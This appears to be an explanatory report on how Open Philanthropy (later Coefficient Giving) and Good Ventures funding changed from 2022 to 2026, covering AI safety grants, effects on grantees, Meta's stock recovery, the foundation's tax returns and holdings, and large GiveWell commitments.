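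AI safety funding, including evaluations, fell by at least a fifth from 2022 to 2024. How much that matters depends on the value of evaluations. Berger wrote that the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the new benchmarks to test whether AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics. *Brief analysis* objected that such tests may reveal when dangerous systems arrive without preventing anyone from building them. If so, $25 million for evaluations was not a substitute for the same amount of research on making systems safe.

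Karnofsky's forecast covered all longtermist grants, though, and those held up better. The database lists about $72 million more in 2022 for the longtermist part of effective altruism community growth, which brings the total with AI grants to about $145 million. Grants for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding came to $168 million in 2024, an increase of 16%, or about 8% after inflation.

The two totals are not exactly comparable. The 2022 total includes AI policy and some general community projects, such as $8.9 million for a coworking space near Harvard, while the 2024 total may leave out policy. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), a separate dataset, combines several funders' grants and adjusts for inflation. A commenter on it calculated that longtermist grants instead fell 13% between 2022 and 2024. The dataset's author later added grants missing from Open Philanthropy's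 database and withdrew an earlier conclusion that effective altruism funding as a whole was declining.

Longtermist funding therefore probably rose or fell only slightly. This was within Karnofsky's forecast but far below the growth Open Philanthropy had planned in early 2022.

### Effects on grantees

Open Philanthropy's published records date $12.3 million of AI grants to November and December 2022, despite the pause in those months. This was 17% of the year's total, the share expected from two average months. Staff had probably approved many of these grants before the pause, and others may have met the exception for strong, urgent requests.

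The largest of them was $5.16 million for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does technical research and tries to bring more people into the field, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. The center received another $4 million in April 2023. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended an "exit grant" of $1,866,559, enough for about one year of operations. An exit grant gives a recipient time to find other money when the funder does not plan to renew its support.

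It is hard to attribute that exit to the higher bar, because the grant page gives no reason for the exit and the April grant came three months after Open Philanthropy had finished setting the bar. The center's results do not explain the exit either. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy listed the center's public statement on extinction risk from AI among the year's most important developments that its funding had contributed to.

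One AI safety project was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy in late 2022 and early 2023 when it received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the project's smaller budget minus exactly $200,000, so the other fund's money in effect saved Open Philanthropy money instead of giving the project more to spend. A member of the project later regretted not explaining that the $200,000 could also pay for other work.

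Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had a similar reduction and thought it was reasonable. His grant covered his salary for a fixed period after an FTX grant fell through, so he had no use for extra money. He added that some projects are worth funding at $100,000 but become worse at $200,000 because they try to grow too fast.

Oliver Habryka preferred that funders split the difference. If one funder thinks a project should have $300,000 and another thinks $500,000, each gives half of its own figure and the project gets $400,000. If the second funder instead reduces its grant by whatever the first gives, the project gets $500,000 either way, so the first funder has little reason to contribute. An Open Philanthropy employee agreed that it was bad practice to offset another funder's gift completely after committing to a grant. In a field with one dominant funder, full offsets can discourage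 the other donors that the field needs.

### A small fund runs short

The Long-Term Future Fund pays individuals and small groups for research, training and career changes. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. In 2022, about 40% of the fund's money came from Open Philanthropy. In 2023, Open Philanthropy was reducing its regular support and offered to add $2 for every $1 from other donors during the transition.

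The fund had unusually good applications and unusually little money that year. Caleb Parikh, one of its managers, guessed that $100 immediately was as useful as $140 three months later, or $350 six months later, after the matching had ended. The match accounts for $300 of the $350, because it added $200 to a $100 gift. The remaining $50 reflects the value of having the money sooner.

Donors could not be sure that the match tripled the effect of their gifts. If Open Philanthropy did not pay the extra $2 to the fund, it might spend them on similar projects. Suppose that a dollar spent elsewhere by Open Philanthropy does *a* times as much good as a dollar in the fund. The total good done by a donated dollar, compared with an unmatched one, is then:

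1 + 2 × (1 − *a*)

The match multiplies the value of a gift by only 1.2 if *a* is 0.9, but by 2.8 if *a* is 0.1. One reader suspected that *a* might be high, or even above 1, because Open Philanthropy may have decided that the fund no longer met its new bar. Parikh saw Open Philanthropy's past grants and its offer of a match as some evidence that it valued the fund more than its own alternatives.

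Another reader asked why the fund did not pay grants in three-month instalments. If money was worth 40% more now than in three months, he would rather support 14 researchers in instalments than 10 in full. The fund's managers replied that even a 12-month grant gives an independent researcher little security. With only three months of pay, people might spend much of their time looking for other jobs, and some would leave for universities or companies. The managers could plan around a written promise of later money, or even borrow against it, but they could not plan around a donor's private intention.

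One manager said the fund would have to consider shrinking or closing if it could expect only about $100,000 a month. It instead granted $6.67 million in 2023, or about $556,000 a month, and planned to grant $8.4 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy gave it $3.1 million in 2023, equal to 46% of its grants that year, so the fund remained almost as dependent on Open Philanthropy as it had been before the shortage.

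Money for beginners was especially important because Open Philanthropy was also paying to train more of them. In 2022 it gave about $5 million to several organisations for MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors. By early 2025, according to Berger, MATS was training more than 100 people a year. One commentator worried in 2024 that the field was training many researchers without enough money to employ them afterwards.

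### What held spending back

In March 2025 Berger said that Open Philanthropy's spending on technical research, $50 million in 2024, had been "too slow" and that it was now catching up. He said the main reasons were that Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire qualified senior staff and had been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. He thought it had also been slow to recognise that better AI models were making technical research more useful. Researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems instead of relying mostly on theory.

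Open Philanthropy was severely short of staff for its AI safety work. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the technical grants, decided in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI progress. Open Philanthropy could not find an experienced outsider to replace her, so Peter Favaloro took over late that year. For several years, no one on staff was clearly responsible for work on information security, such as preventing the theft of AI models, even though Open Philanthropy had recognised its importance early. One reader understood from Cotra's description of the team's history that it had almost no full-time technical grantmakers before November 2022, when Open Philanthropy had already been making AI grants for seven years.

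Berger did not list a lack of capital among the reasons, and the record mostly supports him. Longtermist spending had room to double even under the January 2023 bar, and technical grants fell while Open Philanthropy's assets were recovering. In the same March 2025 review, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy was considering whether to advise Good Ventures to spend much faster on AI risks. A major question was whether it could find enough good projects to fund.

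The loss of FTX money is an even weaker explanation for Open Philanthropy's low spending, because it gave Open Philanthropy more applications to choose from.

The effects of capital and caution are hard to separate completely, because the higher bar was itself a form of caution. A richer funder might have kept funding research with disappointing results in the hope that some of it would eventually succeed. So the market fall and FTX's collapse probably made Open Philanthropy more selective, while the shortage of staff limited how many good projects it could find.

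Consistent with that account, Favaloro's team opened a call for proposals within months of taking over. It aimed to allocate at least $40 million, nearly as much as all technical grants in 2024. By then, Open Philanthropy had built a team and become more optimistic about technical research, so it is unclear from the timing which change mattered more.

### Good Ventures leaves some causes

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" (smaller areas within its main causes) and would not enter new ones in the near term. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Even 5% of everything Open Philanthropy recommended from all donors in 2023, which was more than $750 million, would be only about $38 million. Good Ventures still planned to increase its total giving through Open Philanthropy, so it was not acting to save money.

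The change was much more serious for the affected grantees than for total funding. Berger apologised to them for the unwelcome surprise and for not anticipating it better. His one example of work that Good Ventures would not fund was research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, an area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. Neither organisation published a full list of the areas that Good Ventures was leaving or declining to enter. Some concerned AI, and one commenter named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and possibly gene editing. The overall budget for farm animal welfare did not change.

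Moskovitz explained his reasons in replies to readers. He said that every cause used some of his energy, attention and political influence, and that these were scarcer than money. Insect welfare, for example, did not cost much, but he had thought about it for a long time without being convinced, and the number of small animal causes like it kept growing. He preferred that a donor who believed strongly in such work take it over.

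Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did later. In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant to a group that went on to support Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, through work unrelated to the grant. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed the couple for backing him, and a public clarification helped only a little.

Moskovitz said that he had disagreed with the results of too many grants to keep trusting Open Philanthropy's judgement by default, and that he would rather give up some valuable projects than remain responsible for such grants. Many readers concluded that he was mainly protecting his reputation, an explanation he rejected as too narrow. Good Ventures first tried narrower cuts, but it made broader ones because Moskovitz could not predict from his first impression of a grant whether he would later regret it.

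Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs the online forum LessWrong and had received $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy in September 2022. He said it could no longer get grants, even though thousands of people working on AI safety used its services. The new policy looked to him like a blacklist of certain methods, communities and conclusions. He thought research on digital minds, for example, could affect practical choices about controlling AI systems. He feared that researchers would avoid unusual questions if they could lose their funding for a wrong answer.

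Moskovitz replied that he could not know every grantee, and that communities that wanted complete freedom should find funders who shared their principles. He acknowledged that his decisions had unintentionally made some people more hesitant, and said he would try to reduce this effect.

Good Ventures partly reversed the policy on 1 October 2025. It became open to funding Open Philanthropy's recommendations on digital minds and agreed to consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas case by case. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a very large change, because by then it could also direct other donors to such work. But a project that lost its grant in 2024 had to survive for more than a year before the policy changed.

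### Depending on a stock and depending on a donor

The losses of 2022 and the exits of 2024 affected grantees differently. A funder that loses money drops its weakest grants, but a donor who loses interest in a subject may drop even the best grants in it.

Suppose a donor funds three grants of $10 million each, which do 10, 8 and 6 units of good per dollar. If he loses a third of his money, he drops the weakest grant, and the loss is 60 million units of good. If he instead becomes unwilling to support the second grant's field, that field loses 80 million units. But he still has the $10 million and might spend it on another grant that does 5 units of good per dollar. The total loss would then be 30 million units, though the abandoned field would get none of the redirected money.

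The second case also leaves a better opportunity for other donors. A donor whose bar is 7 would reject the grant worth 6 but take over the one worth 8. Berger said similarly in 2024 that he expected the projects left unfunded to look stronger to other donors. He also said that Open Philanthropy would apply a higher bar to grants that might use much of Good Ventures' limited attention, so the effects could extend beyond the areas Good Ventures had left.

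Selling Meta shares and buying an index fund would have protected grantees from a fall in Meta's price, but not from a change in Moskovitz's views. A rise in the price would not have restored grants he no longer wanted to make. Grantees can also follow a share price daily, but the affected groups learned about the 2024 decision only after the donors had made it.

Still, the growth of the donors' fortune may have contributed to both problems. Moskovitz wrote that Good Ventures reached a point where "the capital felt ~infinite" and assumed the same of everything else it needed. As it expanded, he did not foresee how much attention the additional causes would require. He deferred to Open Philanthropy for a long time, until the burden became too great.

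### Who else would pay?

Berger called the field's reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on catastrophic risks. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy was largely responsible for that reliance. He had helped run the Survival and Flourishing Fund and had started Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to let more donors support this kind of work. By his account, people at or close to Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from both. In 2023 Open Philanthropy declined to fund Lightspeed's development and limited its support for his organisation to LessWrong.

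One commenter was surprised by the complaint, because Tallinn was already funding both programmes and was a truly independent donor. Habryka answered that he had asked for money to build and run Lightspeed, not to give away, and that Lightspeed was meant to attract donors besides Tallinn. He did not think it was crazy for Open Philanthropy to leave the cost to Tallinn, but said the refusal had seriously limited his work.

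Moskovitz agreed that Good Ventures had discouraged other donors and caused further problems by being the sole funder of some work. He accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time. When FTX arrived, he had believed the field was gaining funders, though not yet enough. He wrote that "Tomorrow, there will be more of us" no longer felt true after FTX collapsed. Another commenter regretted that, when the field seemed to have plenty of money, they had discouraged people from taking well-paid jobs in order to donate.

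Others thought the criticism of Good Ventures was unfair. One pointed out that nobody else gave as much to the causes he cared about, and that this would still be true after the exits. Grantees had limited alternatives. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI safety grants at about $30 million in 2023, two thirds of its figure for Open Philanthropy. But that money came mainly from Tallinn, whose fortune it estimates at about $900 million, so a grantee that turned to the fund would mostly be relying on another single donor.

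A reader suggested that Good Ventures make a large, irrevocable gift to an independent grantmaker. Moskovitz had once proposed this, but his staff persuaded him that critics would still hold the couple responsible for every grant. Habryka agreed that they would, but thought the gift would have created a separate source of money. By 2024 he believed it was too late for such a gift.

Moskovitz also said he would be willing to leave Open Philanthropy's board, but argued that his influence came from the lack of other funders, not from his vote. If he was right, changing the board would have done little for a grantee that Good Ventures no longer wanted to support, unless another donor was ready to fund it.

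## Meta's recovery and the foundation's spread into other assets, 2023 to 2025

Meta's share price reached its low on 3 November 2022, a week before Open Philanthropy paused most new AI safety grants. The price then recovered much faster than the grant budget. On 9 November, Meta announced 11,000 layoffs. In February 2023 it promised lower costs and a $40 billion share buyback, and the stock rose 23% in a day. Meta's advertising sales also began to grow again.

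| Date | Meta closing price | Multiple of the low |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2022 | $89 | 1.0 |
| End of 2022 | $120 | 1.4 |
| 15 June 2023 | $282 | 3.2 |
| End of 2023 | $354 | 4.0 |
| 28 June 2024 | $504 | 5.7 |
| End of 2024 | $586 | 6.6 |
| 12 August 2025 | $790 | 8.9 |
| End of 2025 | $660 | 7.4 |

Meta's stock had to rise about 330% to return to its peak. It did so in less than 15 months, closing above its 2021 record on 19 January 2024. The price then kept rising until August 2025. On 30 October 2025 it fell 11% after Meta said its spending on AI would grow faster in 2026.

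Meta's recovery helped the couple's giving only to the extent that they had kept their shares while the price fell. The best evidence that they kept a large number is the foundation's tax return for the year ending June 2023.

### A $1.9 billion gift and a quick sale

Moskovitz gave the foundation $1,911 million in 2023, according to Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation*. All but $4 million came in a gift of publicly traded securities dated 15 June. He gave more that year than the foundation had received in the previous three years combined. The only other donor, the Future of Life Institute, contributed $161,864.

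The return also shows what the foundation sold during the year, in millions of dollars. Alternative investments are assets such as private equity and hedge funds.

| | Sale proceeds | Original cost | Taxable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed securities | 2,012.0 | 235.4 | 1,776.6 |
| Alternative investments | 287.7 | 255.0 | 32.8 |
| Total | 2,299.7 | 490.3 | 1,809.4 |

The foundation's accounts show a gain of $7.4 million on all these sales. Another part of the tax return classifies investment income differently and gives $32.7 million, but both figures are less than 2% of the proceeds. Since the accounts measure gains from the day of the gift, the foundation must have sold most of the stock for about its value when donated.

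The foundation also sold stock quickly. All its corporate stock was worth $881 million at the start of the year, so a gain of $1.78 billion cannot have come mainly from those shares. Most of the gain almost certainly came from the new gift, which the foundation could have sold only in the two weeks between 15 June and the end of its fiscal year.

The original cost of $235 million is higher than expected if the foundation sold only founder's shares, which cost almost nothing. It probably also sold about $235 million of ordinary holdings, such as bonds, for roughly what it had paid. In that case, it sold about $1.78 billion of the donated stock and still had about $130 million of it on 30 June.

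### Was the donated stock Meta?

The return describes the gift only as "publicly traded securities", but most of it was very likely Meta stock.

The low original cost suggests the shares were in a company Moskovitz had founded, and Asana was the only listed one besides Meta. At Asana's price that June, $1.9 billion would have bought roughly 80 million shares, more than a third of the company. The foundation could hardly have sold that many in two weeks, and Moskovitz still owned about half of Asana in 2025.

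The same gift in Meta stock required only about 6.8 million shares, at a time when investors traded more than 20 million on a typical day. Moskovitz also owned enough Meta shares to make the gift. His Class B holding fell by more than 15 million shares between March 2022 and April 2024.

The foundation's list of stocks at the end of June 2023 includes Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and several hundred other companies, but not Meta. This is consistent with the foundation having quickly sold all its Meta shares, but it is weak evidence by itself, because the list would look the same if the foundation had never owned any. The list does suggest that the roughly $130 million of unsold stock, if it existed, was in other companies.

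If the gift was all Meta stock, those 6.8 million shares had been worth about $2.3 billion at the start of 2022, and the couple must have kept at least that many shares while the price fell.

### The tax on the sale

The foundation paid the 1.39% federal excise tax on its gain. The table compares this with the tax Moskovitz would have paid at the top rates if he had sold the same securities himself. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

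| Seller | Tax rate | Tax on the $1,776.6 million gain | Left from $2,012.0 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation | 1.39% | 24.7 | 1,987.3 |
| Moskovitz, federal tax only | 23.8% | 422.8 | 1,589.1 |
| Moskovitz, federal and California tax | 37.1% | 659.1 | 1,352.9 |

By donating the shares first, he saved about $398 million in federal tax, more than the $321 million the foundation paid in grants that year. Including California's tax, he saved about $634 million. These figures leave out the income tax deduction, which he could have claimed for a gift of either cash or stock.

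### The value of waiting

The next example assumes that the whole gift was Meta stock. At $282 a share, $1,907 million corresponds to 6.77 million shares. At other times, the same shares would have been worth:

| Date | Value of 6.77 million Meta shares |
|---|---|
| September 2021 peak | $2.59 billion |
| 3 November 2022 low | $0.60 billion |
| End of 2022 | $0.81 billion |
| 15 June 2023 | $1.91 billion |
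| 28 June 2024 | $3.41 billion |
| End of 2025 | $4.47 billion |

If the foundation had sold these shares at the low, it would have raised $1.3 billion less than it did in June 2023. That difference would pay for about four years of grants at the foundation's fiscal 2023 rate.

The couple could wait for Meta's stock to recover because the foundation had other assets. In July 2022 it held $230 million in cash and savings and $388 million in government bonds, enough for almost two years of grants without selling any stock. A foundation that held only Meta shares would have had to sell some of them near their lowest price to pay its grantees.

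Waiting another year to sell would have raised $1.5 billion more. But that does not make the sale a mistake, because the foundation invested the proceeds in other assets, some of which rose even faster than Meta.

### What the foundation owned in June 2023

On 30 June 2023 the foundation had total assets of $5.86 billion.

| Asset | Millions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate stock | 2,415 | 41% |
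| Private equity | 847 | 14% |
| Private credit (loans made outside banks and bond markets) | 438 | 7% |
| Government bonds | 430 | 7% |
| Cash and savings | 382 | 7% |
| Hedge funds | 353 | 6% |
| Corporate bonds | 295 | 5% |
| Other fixed income | 250 | 4% |
| Real assets, such as property | 213 | 4% |
| Venture capital | 173 | 3% |
| Hedging positions and other items | 67 | 1% |

The corporate stock included $38 million of Asana, or about 1.7 million shares. That was less than 1% of the company, well within the 2% limit on what the foundation could keep. The category also included stakes in three private companies: Impossible Foods at $89 million, the diagnostics company Sherlock Biosciences at $27 million, and the fusion company Helion Energy at $27 million. The foundation had paid Sherlock $17.5 million in 2019 and 2020 to develop a prototype of its technology.

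Five companies accounted for 46% of the corporate stock and 19% of all the foundation's assets.

| Company | Main connection to AI | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and a partnership with OpenAI | 281 |
| Nvidia | Designs most of the chips used to train AI models | 278 |
| TSMC | Manufactures Nvidia's chips | 226 |
| Alphabet | Owns Google and Google DeepMind | 193 |
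| ASML | Makes the machines that print the most advanced chips | 135 |
| Total | | 1,113 |

The foundation had another $375 million in Amazon and ten companies that supply chips, chipmaking equipment, chip design software or networking hardware. These eleven companies and the first five made up 62% of its corporate stock and a quarter of all its assets.

### Diversification or a bet on AI?

After the sale, the foundation was much less exposed to any one company. Its largest holding, Microsoft, was less than 5% of its assets, so it would have lost less than 5% even if a stock like Nvidia had become worthless. If it had kept the whole gift in Meta, that stock would have been about a third of its assets, and another fall like the one in 2022 would have cost it about 21% of the total.

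However, the foundation's stock holdings differed from the market as a whole. It had 41 times as much Nvidia stock as Apple stock, while an ordinary index fund would have held about three times as much Apple as Nvidia, because Apple was then worth about three times as much. The foundation's highest-paid investment manager that year was Value Aligned Research Advisors, a Princeton firm that specialises in AI investments, which received $1.6 million.

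The foundation probably bought much of this stock with the proceeds of the gift. Its stocks and bonds had an average value of $1.87 billion over the year but were worth $3.14 billion at the end, so most of the increase came late. It reported only $19 million of unrealised gains for the year, not counting the income on its alternative investments. Nvidia's price nearly tripled that year, so a large position held from the start would have gained far more than $19 million.

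These companies' shares could easily fall together because they all depend on continued spending on AI. If the 16 AI-related holdings had halved in price, the foundation would have lost about 13% of its assets. That would have been serious, but much less so than in 2022, when the donors' available assets fell by almost half. The foundation's $62 million in hedging positions might have reduced the loss, but its tax return does not show what they protected against.

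The couple's wealth outside the foundation faced the same risk. Meta was one of Nvidia's largest customers, and Moskovitz was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

A funder of AI safety could have a good reason to hold AI stocks, because they will probably rise if AI advances faster than expected, giving the funder more money when safety work seems most urgent. If progress stalls, the funder will lose money but may also need less of it. This argument is weaker for a funder that also pays for malaria nets, since a fall in Nvidia's stock does not reduce the need for nets. The tax return does not include a reason for the AI holdings, so the foundation may simply have expected them to perform well.

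In June 2023 the foundation was better diversified than it would have been with Meta stock, but it had also made a substantial new bet on AI.

### Net assets reach $7.76 billion

The bet paid off the following year. The latest tax return in ProPublica's summary covers the year to June 2024. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year ending June | Contributions received | Charitable disbursements | Net assets at year end |
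|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269.7 | 168.4 | 4,279.1 |
| 2022 | 170.5 | 343.6 | 3,845.9 |
| 2023 | 1,911.4 | 337.7 | 5,648.4 |
| 2024 | 801.2 | 377.4 | 7,760.1 |

In fiscal 2024 the foundation earned $704 million from dividends, gains on sales and other income. Its net assets also grew by $984 million more than its surplus, most likely because investments it had not sold rose in value. Together these were $1.69 billion, or 30% of its net assets at the start of the year. The return was about 26% if all $801 million of the year's gifts arrived on the first day. The S&P 500 returned about 25%, yet the foundation began the year with only 41% of its assets in corporate stock.

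The foundation's five largest AI holdings gained about $940 million over the year, more than half of the total return, assuming it kept them unchanged. The Nvidia shares alone gained about $534 million, more than the foundation disbursed that year. These are estimates from share prices, and the foundation may have bought or sold some of the shares during the year.

Between June 2022 and June 2024, the foundation's net assets doubled, but its yearly disbursements rose by only 10%. The law did not require it to give more. For fiscal 2023 it had to distribute $197 million, and it distributed $338 million. By the end of that year it had built up $271 million in excess payments that it could count towards later requirements.

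Outsiders learn about these changes months later. The foundation signed the return describing its June 2023 portfolio on 15 May 2024, almost 11 months later.

### Grants recover later than the stock

Total recommended grants followed Meta's price only loosely.

| Year | Meta at year end | Change in Meta's price | Total recommended grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $120 | −64% | over $650 million |
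| 2023 | $354 | +194% | over $750 million |
| 2024 | $586 | +65% | over $650 million |
| 2025 | $660 | +13% | over $1 billion |

The figure for 2024 comes from *Coefficient Giving*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the grantmaker. It is consistent with Coefficient Giving's statement that its giving grew by over 50% in 2025. Grants therefore fell by roughly an eighth in 2024, even though Meta's stock had passed its old peak that January.

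Much of the later growth also came from other donors. Good Ventures accounted for about $800 million of the 2025 total, only slightly more than Open Philanthropy recommended across all donors in 2023.

One reason for the delay is that the donors' total assets recovered more slowly than Meta's stock. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reported that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. At the end of 2023, they were still between a quarter and a third below their level at the end of 2021, so this growth would bring them to between 100% and 113% of that level. The recovery therefore took about four years, during which consumer prices rose by about 16%.

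Meta's stock rose 86% over 2024 and 2025 combined, while the S&P 500 returned about 47%. Available assets grew at a rate much closer to the index's, even allowing for the grants Good Ventures paid out. This suggests Meta had become a smaller part of the fortune, although losses on Asana may also have slowed that growth.

### A larger commitment to GiveWell

GiveWell's charities benefited from the recovery in December 2025, when Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million in 2026 funding for them, up from $100 million a year under its 2023 commitment. GiveWell had not expected the support to continue past 2025.

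Coefficient Giving linked the increase to Good Ventures' larger assets and its wish to spend faster. Coefficient Giving lowered its global health bar, but only from about 2,100x to 2,000x. Under the formula described earlier, a 50% increase in spending should lower a bar of 2,100x to about 1,800x if returns fall slowly, or 1,400x if they fall quickly. Coefficient Giving said the bar stayed high because it had found better grants in newer areas, such as reducing lead exposure.

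The biggest single reason for the $175 million, according to Coefficient Giving, was that GiveWell's charities now looked about as cost-effective at the margin as its other global health grants. Its view had changed because of two corrections:

1. In 2025, staff at both organisations estimated the value of a sample of each other's grants. GiveWell's researchers were much more sceptical of Coefficient Giving's policy and research grants than Coefficient Giving was. To allow for this, Coefficient Giving increased the multiplier it applied to GiveWell's estimates from 1.18 to 1.6, or by about 36%.
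2. Coefficient Giving values health 25% more highly than GiveWell does, relative to income. It had assumed that health made up half of the benefits from GiveWell's grants, but now put the share at 77%. This added (1 + 0.25 × 0.77) / (1 + 0.25 × 0.50) − 1, or 6%.

The two corrections together raised the conversion by 44% (1.36 × 1.06). A grant that GiveWell rated at 9 times its benchmark was now worth about 2,000x on Coefficient Giving's scale, just enough to meet the bar, compared with about 1,390x under the old conversion. Without the corrections, Coefficient Giving would have had little reason to increase its support for GiveWell's charities, even with larger assets.

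GiveWell had also raised less from other donors than it had hoped. In April 2023, its middle forecast for 2024 was $421 million, but it raised $307 million. The shortfall left stronger grants unfunded.

At $175 million, GiveWell's share would have been a little over 10% of Coefficient Giving's planned giving for 2026, so the planned total was probably around $1.6 billion, well above the total for 2025.

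Seven months later, Coefficient Giving raised the 2026 commitment to $1 billion. The $175 million had followed gains that Good Ventures already had, but *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the new increase mainly to money that Coefficient Giving expected to receive from Good Ventures and other funders. Much of that money depended on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". Coefficient Giving did not name the assets, and it warned that the money might never arrive.

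A funder that expects more money later has reason to spend more now, and charities need time to hire staff and expand before they can use larger sums. Coefficient Giving also cited rapid progress in AI as a reason to spend more now, because safe and powerful AI could make the world much richer and reduce the need for this kind of aid.

Coefficient Giving halved its global health bar to about 1,000x, roughly its level before the fall and equivalent to 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell had lowered its own threshold from 8 to 6 times the benchmark earlier in 2026. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it had committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected its 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion. With an exponent of 0.375, the formula predicts that increasing spending from $418 million to $1 billion would lower a threshold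 of 8 to about 5.8, close to GiveWell's new threshold of 6.

In August 2026 Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant yet, for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Good Ventures contributed $212 million, partly from the $1 billion, and GiveWell contributed $64 million. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) extended the faster pace to the rest of its global health portfolio.

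On 30 November Coefficient Giving committed another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, as Reid (2026) reported in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*. Of this, $1.5 billion is for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion is for malaria work over two years. The total for 2026 to 2028 is $4.5 billion, more than the foundation's net assets in June 2022. Most of the money has yet to reach charities. By the announcement, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants in 2026, worth about $373 million.

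## Outside donors and the Anthropic stake, 2025 and 2026

Meta's recovery gave Open Philanthropy more money to recommend in grants but left it with the same main donor. Berger had called its reliance on that donor a structural risk, and the 2024 exits had shown that grantees could lose funding even while the donors' fortune was growing. When the organisation became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it also opened its programmes to other donors.

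### Funds that many donors can join

Each former programme area, such as air quality or biosecurity, became a fund that several donors can pay into. Coefficient Giving (2025) invited anyone wanting to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. Donors who prefer to choose individual grants can ask for a list matched to their priorities. Coefficient Giving also draws up such lists in areas where it thinks a wider range of funders is especially important. The advice is free, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025).

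The model for these funds was the Lead Exposure Action Fund of 2024. A donor who had worked with Open Philanthropy before had independently decided to focus on lead poisoning and suggested a pooled fund. Twelve partners eventually committed more than $125 million. Philanthropists had previously spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on lead poisoning. A $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress followed in 2025.

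Coefficient Giving described the change as a long-standing plan rather than protection against another fall in Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune. It wrote that it had stayed separate from Good Ventures because it had always meant to advise other donors too. Tuna told Stanford PACS that the team first had to become large enough to handle her and Moskovitz's giving, and could serve more donors as the couple's giving approached the rate needed to spend down their fortune. Still, a grantmaker with several large donors loses less funding when one of them loses money or interest.

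### Four-fifths from one couple

Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through the organisation in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. The totals below are rounded minimums, so the percentages are approximate.

| Year | All donors | Other donors | Good Ventures | Good Ventures' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | over $650 million | over $100 million | about $550 million | about 85% |
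| 2025 | over $1 billion | over $200 million | about $800 million | about 80% |

Outside giving grew by a larger percentage, but Good Ventures supplied about $250 million of the $350 million increase. If every year outside giving kept doubling and Good Ventures' giving kept growing by 45%, Good Ventures would still provide slightly more than half of the budget in 2029.

Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with Berger. Smith does not break this total down by donor. If outside donors doubled their giving again, to $400 million, Good Ventures would still provide 80% of the $2 billion.

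Pollard (2026) reported the newest running total, more than $8 billion since 2014, in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* on 22 November. Smith's figure in early September was $7 billion, and Coefficient Giving had announced "more than $4 billion" a year earlier. A grantmaker giving $2 billion a year could not have added $4 billion in that time. The oldest figure was probably both out of date and rounded down, and the newest may include commitments not yet paid.

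Good Ventures supplies 80% of Coefficient Giving's funding overall, but a larger share of its AI safety funding. Outside donors gave over $300 million in the two years before the change of name, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that most of it went to global health. If a tenth of the $200 million for 2025 went to AI safety, Good Ventures would have supplied about $389 million of the $409 million in AI safety funding that Manifund lists for Coefficient Giving, and 69% of the whole field's funding. The earlier estimate of 58% assumed that outside donors supported AI safety as heavily as Good Ventures did.

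The amount another donor would have to replace has also grown. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025. They were worth $157 million, over three times the previous year's $46 million. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

Outside donors do not yet give enough to offset much of a fall in the couple's fortune. If Good Ventures had to halve its giving, a budget that was 80% Good Ventures money would shrink by 40%, and an AI safety budget that was 95% Good Ventures money would shrink by 47.5%.

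### Asana in December 2026

Asana's stock never recovered as Meta's did. Moskovitz stepped down as chief executive in 2025 but remained board chair. The wiki entry *Coefficient Giving* lists him in that role in July 2025. On 2 December 2026 the stock traded at $9.46, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Asana Drops 8.7% After Filing Q3 2027 Earnings Report* (2026). That was 93% below its 2021 peak and 65% below the price at which it began trading in 2020.

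The company itself had grown. Its latest quarterly revenue was $219 million, more than in the whole year before its listing, and it had returned to profit after two quarters of losses. But its net retention rate was 97%, meaning existing customers as a group were spending 3% less than a year before.

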